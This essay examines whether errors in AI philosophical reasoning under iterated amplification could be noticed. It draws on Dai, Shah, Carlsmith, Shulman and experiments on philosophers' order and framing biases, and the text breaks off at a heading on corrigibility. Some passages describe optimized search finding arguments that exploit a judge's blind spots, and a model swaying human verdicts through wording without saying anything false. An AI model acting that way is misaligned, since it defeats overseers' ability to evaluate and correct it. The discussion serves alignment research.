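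In another test, Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept the candidates the same and changed only what the comparator could see. Giving it access to the rest of the software project raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 24% to 40%. This matters for the dispute about small pieces, because a judge who sees only a fragment of an argument may lose much of the advantage over chance that the method needs.

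They also prove that total error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, even if each step depends on earlier ones. But the proof assumes that the selector keeps its advantage at every step the system reaches, and their experiments mostly tested the choice between finished answers. They never trained a new model on the selected answers, so the results don't show how much of the gain would survive distillation.

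### What a judge of philosophical arguments would have to do

In iterated amplification, the selector on the copy question would be H, copies of A[n], or H helped by copies. Without an answer key, nobody can measure how well that selector recognizes good philosophy. If that ability comes only from A[n], a preference for principles in A[n] can affect both the proposals and the choice between them.

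The judge also has to accept good answers that look unusual. If a critic wrongly rejects a good argument 5% of the time and ten independent critics must all approve it, the argument will be rejected about 40% of the time. In the software tests, requiring unanimous approval from five critics gave slightly worse results than requiring approval from one. Requiring unanimity might do more harm to an original view about personal identity, since critics who learned from earlier answers would have seen few like it.

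Above all, the judge has to do better than chance on each question. Suppose one judge prefers the better of two arguments 55% of the time on every question, making independent mistakes each time. A second judge always gives the same verdict on a given question, and is right on 90% of questions. The second judge would score far higher on an ordinary test. But if each judge answers every question a thousand times and the majority verdict is used, the first is wrong less than 1% of the time, while the second is still wrong on 10% of questions. If H asked both about the scanned copy, the first judge's votes would split almost evenly and the second's would be unanimous, whether or not they were right.

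## Why might errors in philosophical reasoning go unnoticed?

If engineers all agree on a mistaken calculation, the bridge will still sag. Philosophers rarely get this kind of correction. Dai thinks this makes it dangerous to train a model on the record of human philosophy, and his argument depends on his view of what philosophers are doing.

### A slow way of handling unfamiliar cases

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai asks why people have no settled method for some questions, and starts from a known weakness of machine learning. A model trained on one range of cases keeps applying what it learned to cases outside that range, with results Dai describes as essentially random. People have this problem too, but they sometimes notice that a case is unlike earlier ones and feel confused. They can then stop and think about how to extend their ideas to it. One of his examples is whether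 insects deserve moral concern. The copy question is similar, since people learned the phrase "same person" in a world where nobody is ever in two places at once.

A commenter compares this confusion to seeing a coin come up tails after 1,000 heads. A sensible gambler becomes less sure about the coin and goes back to gathering evidence. Distillation could remove this useful warning. If H worries all day about the copies in Oslo and Lima and finally writes "no", A[1] learns to answer "no" without the worry. In the next round, H gets a quick, confident answer to a question that should have made everyone more careful.

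Dai thinks philosophy can perhaps handle any problem, but that it is painfully slow. A proof can settle a mathematical dispute, perhaps after a round or two of finding and fixing gaps, whereas every philosophical argument invites a counterargument, so the dispute may never be settled.

He compares philosophy to a general Turing machine, an idealized computer that can change its earlier output. Such a machine solves a problem if it eventually stops changing its answer and that answer is correct. Suppose the problem is whether a program ever stops running. The machine writes "no", runs the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program stops. Its final answer is always right, but someone who sees "no" after a million steps can't tell whether that answer is final.

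### Learning from the record

If people had only one such machine and needed its answers, they would want to understand it and build more. If they couldn't, they could protect it. For philosophy, Dai says, this might mean halting technological progress, or letting simulated people reflect in a safe virtual environment and having AIs take their goals from those people. People could also train a model on the machine's visible behaviour, but Dai says the machine may have internal states that nobody can observe. He adds that unless people understand how the machine works, they have no good way to tell whether the model will eventually settle on the same answers.

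Suppose the training record covers the machine's first million steps on many programs. A model can fit this record perfectly if it can change its answer from "no" to "yes" at any step up to 1,000,000 but never afterwards. This model is wrong about every program that stops later, and no test limited to a million steps could reveal the error.

Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities. People propose ideas and arguments and evaluate them, and what they have considered gradually changes some hidden state that affects how they do both. He thinks a model might learn to evaluate arguments reasonably well. Learning to propose them is harder because there are few examples, and the hidden state may be impossible to learn because nobody can see it.

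The weight H gives to principles could be part of such a state. Suppose it starts at 0.50 and falls by 0.01 whenever a principle leads H to an absurd conclusion. This happens twice during the year in which H's answers are recorded, so the weight ends the year at 0.48. A model with a constant weight of 0.49 would match almost every recorded answer. After ten more absurd conclusions, H's weight is 0.38. On a question where H follows principle only if the weight is above 0.45, H now follows intuition, but the model still gives the answer based on principle.

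This is less of a problem for iterated amplification than for training on a fixed archive, because H takes part in every round and can pass on a change of mind. But nobody in HCH works for more than a day, so HCH, which the models are supposed to imitate, lacks the slow part of what Dai describes.

### No answer key

Researchers can measure some imitation error by holding out a set of questions, putting them to both Amplify(H, A[n]) and A[n+1], and counting the differences. But A[n] influences the answers from Amplify(H, A[n]), so this measures only the latest round's error.

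Even that measurement is difficult if people are inconsistent. Suppose the amplified system, asked the same questions on two different days, contradicts itself on 10% of them, and the new model disagrees with it on 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the one-point difference with an ordinary statistical test, researchers would need about 15,000 questions in each comparison. At one question a day and 250 working days a year, H would need 60 years to answer that many questions once. A 20-point difference would be easy to detect, but the model might have changed its verdicts for good reasons.

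In the comments on Dai's essay, one reader proposes building better and better models of philosophy and checking them against each other and against human reasoning they were not trained on. Two models would count as agreeing if each rated the other's answer acceptable, even if their answers differed. The reader has some hope that the models would start to agree fairly early. Dai replies that the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody knows to test because nobody has realized they exist.

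Many philosophers, for example, accepted that knowledge is justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a similar case, a woman looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief about the time is true and justified, but most people would deny that she knows the time. A set of test questions written in 1950 would probably have included no such case, so a model that equated knowledge with justified true belief would have passed.

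Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether philosophy is worse off than other fields. Most scientific experiments have to take place in the physical world, so they produce little data for a model to learn from. Philosophical writing is plentiful, and much of it is online. He expected AI systems to end up with roughly the same mix of abilities as people, in which case their philosophy would not fall especially far behind their science.

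Dai answered that there is probably at least ten times as much scientific and technical writing. He gave more weight to researchers in those fields being able to check their work against experiments, simulations and real-world outcomes. Even a few such results make it much harder for research to go badly off course, so developers can safely rely more on machine learning. Shah accepted this for AIs that work on problems directly, but he suspected that there is too little data for that approach and that AIs will have to rely on human reasoning, as in iterated amplification. He thought that the lack of ground truth would then be a reason for pessimism about solving metaphilosophy, but wouldn't show that technology will pull further ahead.

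Dai makes the stronger case on whether errors would be noticed. A large body of philosophical writing can teach a model to argue as philosophers do, but it contains defences of both the bodily account and the memory account and doesn't show which is right. Shah's prediction about abilities has held up better. Forethought's guest post on AI philosophy rates current models' answers somewhere between those of most undergraduates and those of doctoral students. Dai had allowed that AIs might acquire philosophical ability in the same way humans did, since nobody understands how that happened. But he considered it risky to rely on this, and Shah agreed that the argument was strong. Dai also asked how anyone would know if AIs that seemed to be helping with philosophy were in fact leading it in the wrong direction.

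### Graders with the same bias

One proposal, which Forethought calls the escalating ladder, is to let philosophers grade AIs on their philosophical skill until some AIs are better than the philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This depends on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Readers of Derek Parfit, for example, can tell that his work is very good without being able to match it. The graders are supposed to judge how well an AI reasons, whether or not they like its conclusion.

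This rule would not stop the drift in the invented case. Suppose an essay on the copy question spends ten pages on memory and character and one paragraph on Oslo and Lima. H would mark the essay down for neglecting a serious objection. A[11] gives principles more weight than H does, so it may judge one paragraph to be enough. Even if A[11] follows its instructions and ignores the essay's conclusion, its bias still affects its judgment of how much attention an objection deserves.

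The guest post suggests looking for agreement among several AIs, which would help only if they didn't share the same bias. It also concedes that an ideal Kantian philosopher may be no better or worse than an ideal utilitarian. If so, greater skill would not bring agreement. Graders might also at some point stop being able to recognize work better than their own.

Some problems are no easier to check than to solve. Confirming that a chess move is the best one available generally takes as much searching as finding it. Philosophy may be similar if a good argument is one that survives every objection, since each objection may have a reply, and each reply may face a further objection.

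Fin Moorhouse of Forethought doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. The Forethought interview that presents his doubts also covers the danger that graders reject moral reasoning because it looks weird to them, and so lock in something mediocre.

Human graders don't provide a neutral starting point either. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai argues that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree, even within a single tradition. Whoever chooses the first graders has to impose one tradition on everyone else, reproduce the whole range of traditions along with their mistakes, or find a compromise. Dai finds none of these options acceptable.

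### Standards that change with the conclusions

So far the grader's standards have stayed fixed while the models changed, but in philosophy the standards themselves are open to argument. Carlsmith points out that when people extend a concept to new cases, they can also disagree about what counts as consistent with the old ones. One commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* observes that physicists can usually define their basic terms and move on, but philosophers also have to study how people form categories, and they can do so only by using categories.

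Suppose someone asks A[11] whether it gives principles too much weight. To answer, it has to weigh the principle that odd cases shouldn't overturn an otherwise good account against an uneasy feeling that something about Oslo and Lima has been missed. It gives the principle a weight of 0.61 and concludes that its weighting is fine. H would have weighted the two equally and might have become worried.

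Reflective equilibrium can even make the drift look like progress. A[11] is quicker than H to drop intuitions that contradict principles it accepts, so it has fewer conflicts left and would score higher than H on any test of consistency. Forethought's guest post acknowledges that reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent, and that if the starting points are wrong, the result can be coherent and false. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks it could be a mistake to build reflective equilibrium into the definition of the philosophy AIs should do. Some philosophers reject the method, so a model trained to follow it would be taking a side in an open dispute.

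Shah tried to justify his optimism by suggesting that, over the last few centuries, philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology has created harmful new situations. He then pointed out that this isn't a very good argument, because if our ancestors' values had become corrupted, we would not see it as corruption.

A change in H's own judgment is harder to fix than the lack of an answer key. Researchers could store H's first-round answers and compare them with later ones, which would show that the verdict on the copy had changed from no to yes. But if working with the models has changed H by round 20, H may see the old answers as immature. A person kept away from the project would be a better judge, but might not be able to follow the later arguments.

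### Arguments that win without being good

If a model can learn to evaluate arguments, developers may be tempted to have a computer search for the highest-scoring argument. Dai says this might work, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident, without a deeper understanding of metaphilosophy, that it won't lead to disaster, especially in the long run. The search would leave out how people come up with arguments and how their thinking changes as they do so.

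Whether a judge picks a bad argument can depend on how the arguments were generated. Suppose that one in 10,000 possible arguments is bad but exploits a blind spot that makes the judge rate it above every good argument. If ten people each propose one argument at random, the chance that at least one of the ten is such an argument is about 0.1%. If a computer searches through 100,000 arguments, the chance is more than 99.99%, and the search will then return a bad argument as its best result. The judge is equally reliable in both cases, and it was safe with human proposals only because people rarely came up with the arguments that fool it.

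The following argument might fool a judge on the copy question. A person is a pattern of memories and character. A song is also a pattern, and it can play in Oslo and Lima at the same time without becoming two songs. So the woman can be in both cities, and two copies are no problem for the memory account. This comparison hides a shift in meaning. Two performances of a song can differ while the song stays the same, but the woman in Oslo and the woman in Lima can each be in pain without the other feeling it, and people who ask about survival usually want to know about a particular individual. H might notice the shift in this short version but miss it in one that a computer had improved over thousands of attempts, and would then feel that they had finally understood the problem.

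Dai writes in his comment on Carlsmith's essay that human evaluations don't seem safe when something far more capable than a human optimizes against them. If evaluators missed an error, distillation would spread it, because the next model would learn the conclusion and perhaps the fallacy behind it.

### Consequences many steps away

A wrong philosophical answer can go unnoticed for a long time because the problem lies in one of its implications. HCH's answer was that the copy is the woman as long as only one copy exists. Suppose the scan destroys the woman's brain and a copy wakes up in Oslo. Under HCH's answer, that copy is the woman until a technician in Lima starts a second one, even though nothing in Oslo has changed and the first copy may never hear about Lima. Many people find this very hard to accept, since whether someone has survived seems to depend only on what happened to that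 person.

This consequence is only a step or two away, so H would probably find it after thinking for long enough. Other consequences may be many steps away, through the law of debts and inheritance and then through rules about who may vote. If the chance that someone follows up each step is one half, the chance of finding a contradiction ten steps away is about one in a thousand. Splitting the work among people who see only fragments makes finding it even less likely, because the person who works out the voting rule may not know that it rests on a claim about identity.

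When a bad consequence does appear, people may disagree about whether it is bad. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. People who take only the closed box leave with more money on average. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* met someone who admitted this and still argued for taking both boxes. The commenter sees this as a sign of how easily philosophers get stuck in wrong answers. A second commenter replies that the average winnings are almost stated in the problem, so people who would take both boxes have always known about them. Some of them hold that if the predictor is perfect, the choice isn't free, so the case is irrelevant to how they should choose. A defender of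 HCH's answer could likewise accept that the woman's survival in Oslo depends on a technician in Lima and still keep the answer.

In the meantime, people may act on the answer. Carlsmith points out that philosophical mistakes are everywhere and usually aren't catastrophic, but one could be if it became locked in or went uncorrected for too long. There is a separate dispute about whether an AI that accepts correction could repair such mistakes afterwards.

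### Would methods that work in science carry over?

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run consequences of advanced AI, is more hopeful. In a 2023 exchange with Dai, he argued that science and prediction markets correct themselves, though imperfectly, and that aligned AI could strengthen the processes that let them do so. AIs could check claims for consistency, cross-examine each other, and test themselves on forecasts and on questions with known answers. They could do this on every subject, including philosophy, using very few resources. He expects strong agreement to result if this can be made to work.

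Philosophers already use consistency checks and cross-examination, but forecasts and questions with known answers come from outside philosophy, so Shulman needs a way to connect them to it. In his plan, as Forethought describes it, developers would train several very capable AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", which specify such things as how far to trust intuitions and how much to value simplicity. They would find out which AI does best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then trust its answers on questions nobody can check.

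Using physics tests to choose a constitution would avoid the problem of graders with the same bias, because the answers would be checked by experiment. But human intuitions about physics are often wrong, as when people expect a heavy stone to fall much faster than a light one. The tests might therefore favour an AI that puts a weight of 0.61 or more on principles, and that AI would answer that the copy is the woman. This may well be right if personal identity is like physics. But if the answer depends partly on how people would extend their own concept, their intuitions are part of what makes an answer correct, and the tests will have selected an AI that gives those intuitions too little weight.

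Forethought's guest post acknowledges this weakness and says that moral questions in particular may require the right intuitions to begin with. But it suggests that very capable AIs would lack some common human biases, such as ignoring the scale of a problem, and that developers could combine the views of several successful AIs.

Dai told Shulman that he hadn't seen the ideas in enough detail to judge them. He was suspicious of the claim that the same AI methods would happen to work equally well for science and philosophy, since people understand scientific reasoning much better than philosophical reasoning and seem to make progress in the two fields in different ways. When someone suggested that intelligence and careful thinking might be enough for both, he answered that cryptographers need plenty of both qualities, but most of them, as far as he can tell, are not particularly good philosophers.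 The cryptographer example is weak evidence because it relies on Dai's judgment of who is good at philosophy.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson, former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and that it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. As Cleo Nardo explains in *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), this view attributes progress in philosophy to small contributions from thousands of researchers. Nardo infers that an AI able to carry out the methods of the other sciences could also do philosophy, and that many copies could work on small problems in parallel. Nardo earlier leaned towards Williamson's view but now thinks Dai is more likely to be right, though not confidently.

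Dai replied by asking why, if philosophy is just another science, our understanding of it lags so far behind our understanding of mathematics and science. Logic and set theory give a formal account of mathematics, and Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and its fit with the evidence, does something similar for science. Dai considered both far from perfect, but argued that philosophy has nothing remotely like them.

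The lack of a formal theory can't fully explain why errors go unnoticed. Scientists were catching mistakes long before they had a formal theory such as Solomonoff induction, because experiments failed. Williamson may be right that philosophers reason much as other researchers do, which would be a reason to hope that AIs can learn to do it. But that wouldn't explain how anyone finds errors in the reasoning. Mathematicians run few experiments, but they can check a proof line by line, and nobody can check the verdict on the copy that way.

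### Ways to check anyway

Carlsmith compares philosophy with other work that is hard to evaluate, such as long-range forecasting and arguments that a new AI system is safe. Nobody in 2025 could easily check a forecast about 2027, but researchers could see which shorter or older forecasts came true and learn which kinds of reasoning to trust. They could also test safety arguments on systems that would do little harm if the arguments failed. Philosophers, especially in ethics, never get such outcomes to check against. People can observe how opinion changes and where philosophers come to agree, but this doesn't show whether the consensus is right.

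Carlsmith suspects that different alien species would arrive at similar ways of arguing about safety, since the systems either cause harm or don't, though they might not arrive at similar ethics. If so, an AI could pick up sound safety reasoning from its other training more easily than it could pick up a human way of doing philosophy. He expects very capable AIs to know how humans would reason about a philosophical question, and is more concerned about whether they will reason that way themselves.

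He still thinks people can make progress now, mostly with tools that serve other hard-to-check research. Developers can collect excellent examples of human philosophy, preferably ones that apply a principle to a new case in practice, and train related skills such as logic, calibration and sensitivity to language. They can have the best human judges evaluate arguments those judges couldn't have written, and then use AI assistance to evaluate arguments beyond the judges' own level. Researchers can let AIs reflect on their views, or even modify themselves in a contained setting, and observe where they end up. They can also examine models' internals for signs of how they reason, and AIs can help with all of this.

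Experiments on how models generalize could have caught the drift in the invented case. Researchers could give H and A[11] a series of cases in which the principle stays at a strength of 2 while the intuition gets gradually stronger, and record when each verdict changes. H would change from yes to no when the intuition passed 2, and A[11] only when it passed about 3.1. The gap would show that their weights differ, even though nobody knows the right answer to any of the cases. The test needs H's unaided judgment on simple cases, preferably recorded before the first round. It also works only for differences that someone has thought to look for, so it doesn't resolve Dai's point about unknown classes of problems.

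Dai appreciated the attention to the subject but thought Carlsmith understated the difficulties. Human feedback is slow and expensive and has no trustworthy foundation, and Dai doubts that existing or foreseeable tools can solve this. He finds the published results of AI-assisted evaluation underwhelming and expects it to have particular trouble with philosophy. An AI may also look philosophically competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy. If AIs overtook people in most fields but remained poor philosophers, he thought it would probably be too late to stop. He later noticed one narrow way to avoid this, which is for the AIs themselves to recognize that they are bad at philosophy and understand the implications. He expects that AIs will probably lack this competence too, but that it may be somewhat easier to instil.

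Most of Carlsmith's methods, like the escalating ladder, need someone who can recognize a better philosophical argument. Researchers have begun to measure how well people and models do this.

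## How reliably can people and models judge philosophical arguments?

Researchers can detect some philosophical errors without knowing the right answer. If two people answer yes and no to a question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. If someone's verdict changes because a researcher reworded the case, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Researchers have measured both kinds of inconsistency in professional philosophers and begun to compare philosophers with models.

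### How far philosophers agree

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the views of 1,785 academic philosophers, 23% of those invited to take a survey in late 2020. One of the 40 main questions is close to the copy question and concerns a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. Of the respondents, 35% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, 40% said the person dies, and 25% gave some other response.

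If one of the two main answers is right, at most 40% of the respondents gave it. Of the 1,186 philosophers who took a side, 53% chose death and 47% chose survival, so two of them picked at random would agree about half the time. Whichever answer is right, those who took a side were right about as often as if they had guessed.

Agreement is much higher on some other questions:

| Question | Most common answer | Main rival |
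| --- | --- | --- |
| Is there an external world that people can know about? | yes, 80% | no, it depends on the mind, 7% |
| Would you enter a machine that simulates a pleasant life? | no, 77% | yes, 13% |
| Should you divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one? | yes, 63% | no, 13% |
| Should you push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley and save five? | no, 56% | yes, 22% |
| In Newcomb's problem, how many boxes should you take? | two, 39% | one, 31% |
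| Does a person survive the teletransporter? | no, 40% | yes, 35% |

High agreement among philosophers is weak evidence that they judge reliably, because they read many of the same books and train under one another. Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so they don't offer majority opinion as a guide to the truth. They drew their survey questions mostly from the English-language analytic tradition.

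The survey also asked which methods are most useful or important in philosophy. About 50% accepted intuition-based philosophy and 29% rejected it. Graders drawn from this population would disagree about whether A[11], which gives principles a weight of 0.61, has a fault.

Philosophers can disagree about conclusions and still be good at comparing arguments. In a 1991 study, Kuhn found that philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. But a philosopher who is generally good at evaluating arguments may still misjudge a particular case.

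### Order effects

Many philosophers use judgments about imagined cases as evidence. When experiments showed that irrelevant details influence ordinary people's judgments about such cases, some philosophers replied that training would protect experts. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this "expertise defense" with variants of the trolley problem. In Switch, you can divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing someone into its path.

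Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. People who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then judge Switch almost as harshly, while those who saw Switch first were more likely to approve of Switch and still condemn Push.

Order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. After presenting the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. The doctrine would justify treating Push as worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second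 pair of cases worked in the same direction, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. Among people with doctorates who specialized in ethics or claimed competence in it, the figures were 62% and 29%.

In Schwitzgebel's interpretation, philosophers in such cases are better at finding principles to justify their verdicts than at applying principles consistently. This would complicate the invented case, in which H weighs principles against intuitions as if they were separate. If an intuition has already influenced which principle H accepts, H counts that intuition twice.

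A larger 2015 study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, supported only part of this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The order effect on verdicts recurred. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch as equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 45% when Push came first. But the order effect on principles disappeared, as philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at almost the same rate in both conditions (59% and 62%).

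One result still suggests that cases can influence principles. Some participants saw Drop instead of Push. In Drop, you pull a lever that opens a trapdoor, so the victim dies without anyone touching them. Later, 32% of the philosophers who had seen Drop said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

### Wording, reflection and expertise

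The 2015 study also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. Another version describes the same options by how many people will die. Schwitzgebel and Cushman combined the results with those of a similar scenario about a nuclear accident. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky option when the first scenario they saw was worded in terms of deaths, and 32% when it was worded in terms of lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

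Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection and expertise make people's judgments less sensitive to the order and wording of cases. They asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long on the trolley cases, but order and wording affected them just as much. Participants who were familiar with the cases, or who claimed expertise or a stable opinion before the experiment, were no less affected either. Among philosophy professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated the trolley cases equally was 26% when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, it was 42% and 52%. The difference between these groups could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that specialists' judgments are more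 stable.

The wording effect may have a more charitable explanation. Mandel (2014) suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, it makes sense to prefer the certain option in the "saved" version and the gamble in the "die" version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the second scenario each person saw should then have shown the same pattern, since its wording was no different. Instead, answers to it moved towards an even split, presumably because people remembered their first answer. Experts on framing would also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that some other rational explanation may exist. They still suspect that some high level of expertise would protect a philosopher, but they found no evidence of such a level.

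In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects in a preregistered study (with predictions and analysis fixed in advance). Framing influenced moral philosophers overall, somewhat less than it influenced laypeople, but not significantly so. Philosophers seemed to do better on one scenario, in which a man can save five swimmers by luring a shark towards a fisherman. Laypeople's agreement that he should do it depended on whether the question mentioned saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman, while philosophers showed no significant effect. In the comments, one of the researchers accepts that this result would not survive a correction for testing several scenarios, but would bet on it replicating.

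Earlier work had found that philosophers judge a case differently depending on whether they imagine themselves or someone else acting in it. In the same test, Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group, although their study was large enough that they would probably have detected one. So the evidence doesn't show that every irrelevant detail influences philosophers, and Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody can predict by reflection alone which ones will.

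Other influences on judgment differ from person to person. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) found in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* that experts' views on free will varied with their personality. Biases of this kind may partly cancel in a mixed group of philosophers, but copies that learned H's biases would all share them.

### A model of Daniel Dennett

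The closest thing to a direct test of distilling one philosopher is *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and others trained GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They then asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best ones. When 25 experts on Dennett tried to pick his real answer out of each set of five, they succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the researchers had expected.

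If experts either recognized Dennett's answer or guessed at random among all five, a success rate of 51% would mean they recognized it about 39% of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51). They could probably rule out some of the weaker answers before guessing, in which case they recognized Dennett's even less often.

The most informative question was whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett answered that today's smart machines don't have beliefs because they can't act on them, and joked that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. One of the model's answers said that some existing robots already have beliefs. Eleven of the 25 experts picked that answer as Dennett's, and five picked his own.

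Schwitzgebel explains why in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025). For most of his career, Dennett argued that something has beliefs if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it does, and he explicitly included chess computers. He became much more sceptical about AI late in life, but only a small part of his writing reflects that. The experts knew his work well, and the model's answer fitted most of it better than his own answer did.

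The model's answer was wrong by Dennett's present view, but it was arguably more faithful to his published work than his own answer was. Dai worries that a model that learns from the record can match past answers and miss a later change of mind, and that seems to have happened here with a real philosopher. The experts missed the change too. If H changed H's mind about the scanned copy, experts who knew only H's earlier answers might reject the new answer and approve a model that still gave the old one.

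A reader suggested giving recent writings more weight in training. Schwitzgebel agreed this should be possible but warned that relying too much on a small set of texts can make the results strange or unstable. Aaron Zimmerman suggested that Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further, so a model would need to question itself to do the same. Amplification provides something like this, with H asking the questions.

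Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma, who built a model of him, argues that such models involve a trade-off between fidelity and novelty. A perfectly faithful model could only quote, but one that departs too far from the person's texts becomes generic. Iterated amplification needs novelty, and there is no text to compare the model with on questions that H has never answered.

The Dennett experiment measured resemblance, which its researchers treat as only an indirect sign of quality. An expert might recognize Dennett by his jokes, and a paragraph can sound exactly like him but contain a bad argument. Because the answers were short, the experiment didn't test whether a model could sustain a line of reasoning over many pages. It also involved only one round of training, with no second model learning from the first. A current model would probably imitate Dennett better than GPT-3 did, which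 would make the experts' task harder without showing whether the reasoning had improved.

### Comparisons with newer models

In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) compared a large language model with groups of people, using an earlier survey of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science on scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. The model impersonated each participant, based on that person's background and beliefs, and responded to the same 30 statements. These included "Electrons exist" and the claim that the imperceptible objects of physics are "only useful fictions".

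On average, the model's answers differed from people's by only a few percent, but a matching average can hide large differences between individuals. If half of a group fully accepts a statement and half fully rejects it, the group's average is the same as if everyone were undecided. The model also had information about the people it was imitating, which A[n] would not have when H faces a new question.

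The small differences are more relevant to drift. The impersonated scientists and philosophers leaned less towards realism than the real ones did, and they shared this error because one model produced them all. They were also clearly more coherent, meaning that their answers to different statements fitted together better. A[11] would show the same pattern, but there are more ordinary explanations, since some people probably answer a long questionnaire carelessly and others haven't made up their minds about electrons.

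*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results. The study followed 16 philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025. The researchers interviewed them every year and had them rate answers by people and by an AI system without knowing which was which. The participants thought the AI was good at formal logic and at reproducing knowledge, but consistently found it weak in originality and in dialectical reasoning, the back-and-forth of objection and reply. Over that time, they went from resisting the technology to using it as a tool, and then to doubting on principle that it could do philosophy at all.

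If these ratings are accurate, the AI was weakest at the skills that matter most for the copy question. Formal logic can show that two people can't both be identical to one person, but it can't settle how much this should count against the memory account. Weak originality would also limit selection, because selection can only pick from what the copies propose.

The blind ratings are better evidence than the interviews, since the participants couldn't mark an answer down just because a machine wrote it. But 16 people is a small sample, and models have improved quickly since the study began. The ratings also depend on the judgment of philosophers, whose reliability is part of the question.

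### What this means for voting and selection

Voting can repair errors only if voters do better than chance on the question and don't all make the same mistake. The wording experiment gives a rough idea of how badly these conditions can fail. If the gamble is really the better of the two programmes, 68% of the philosophers who read about lives saved chose wrongly. If the certain option is better, 79% of those who read about deaths chose wrongly. Either way, at least 68% were wrong under one of the wordings. When three voters each independently have a 68% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 76% of the time.

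Perhaps neither programme is better, since both save 200 people on average. In that case nobody chose wrongly, but the result of the vote would still depend on the wording.

The same figures indicate how many independent voters such a group is worth. Suppose that a coin toss picks the wording, everyone reads the same version, and the philosophers otherwise choose independently. The correlation between any two votes is then:

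γ = ((0.79 − 0.32)/2)² / (0.555 × 0.445) ≈ 0.22

Here 0.555 is the average share who choose the gamble. A hundred of these philosophers are equivalent to about 4.3 independent voters by the formula in *Odds Law*, and adding more philosophers can't raise that above about 4.5. The calculation uses one unusually strong effect, so it doesn't apply to philosophical questions in general.

Mixing the wordings would help. If half the voters read about deaths and half about lives saved, about 55% would choose the gamble, and nobody could reverse the result by picking a wording for the whole group. H could do something similar by having some copies consider the women in Oslo and Lima first, while others start with a single copy who comes home to her children. But H has to know which details to vary, and A[n] would probably write many of the descriptions that H reads. Judging by the wording experiment,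 a model that always described the options as deaths could more than double the share of philosophers choosing the gamble without saying anything false.

Using a model as the judge wouldn't automatically solve this problem. A model that imitated philosophers perfectly would also choose the gamble 79% of the time under one wording and 32% under the other. It would have to depart from human judgment to be more consistent, and its more consistent answers could still be wrong.

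The most important number for selection is still missing. It is σ in Sunkaraneni and colleagues' formula, where a judge prefers the better of two candidates with probability ½ + σ. The survey counted conclusions, the framing experiments measured changes in verdicts, and the Dennett experiment measured recognition of an author. None of these gives σ for philosophical arguments, even with people as judges. The two studies of newer models don't give it either, nor do they measure how often separate models make the same philosophical mistake. The high correlations between models' errors came from questions with known answers, and the correlation for philosophy could be lower or higher.

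## Could an AI that stays correctable repair its philosophical errors later?

If even specialists judge philosophical arguments unreliably, some errors will probably get through every round. Christiano hopes each round will preserve corrigibility, a model's disposition to help its overseers notice and correct its mistakes. If A[20] still has that disposition, people may be able to correct its remaining philosophical errors later.

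### Preserving one disposition

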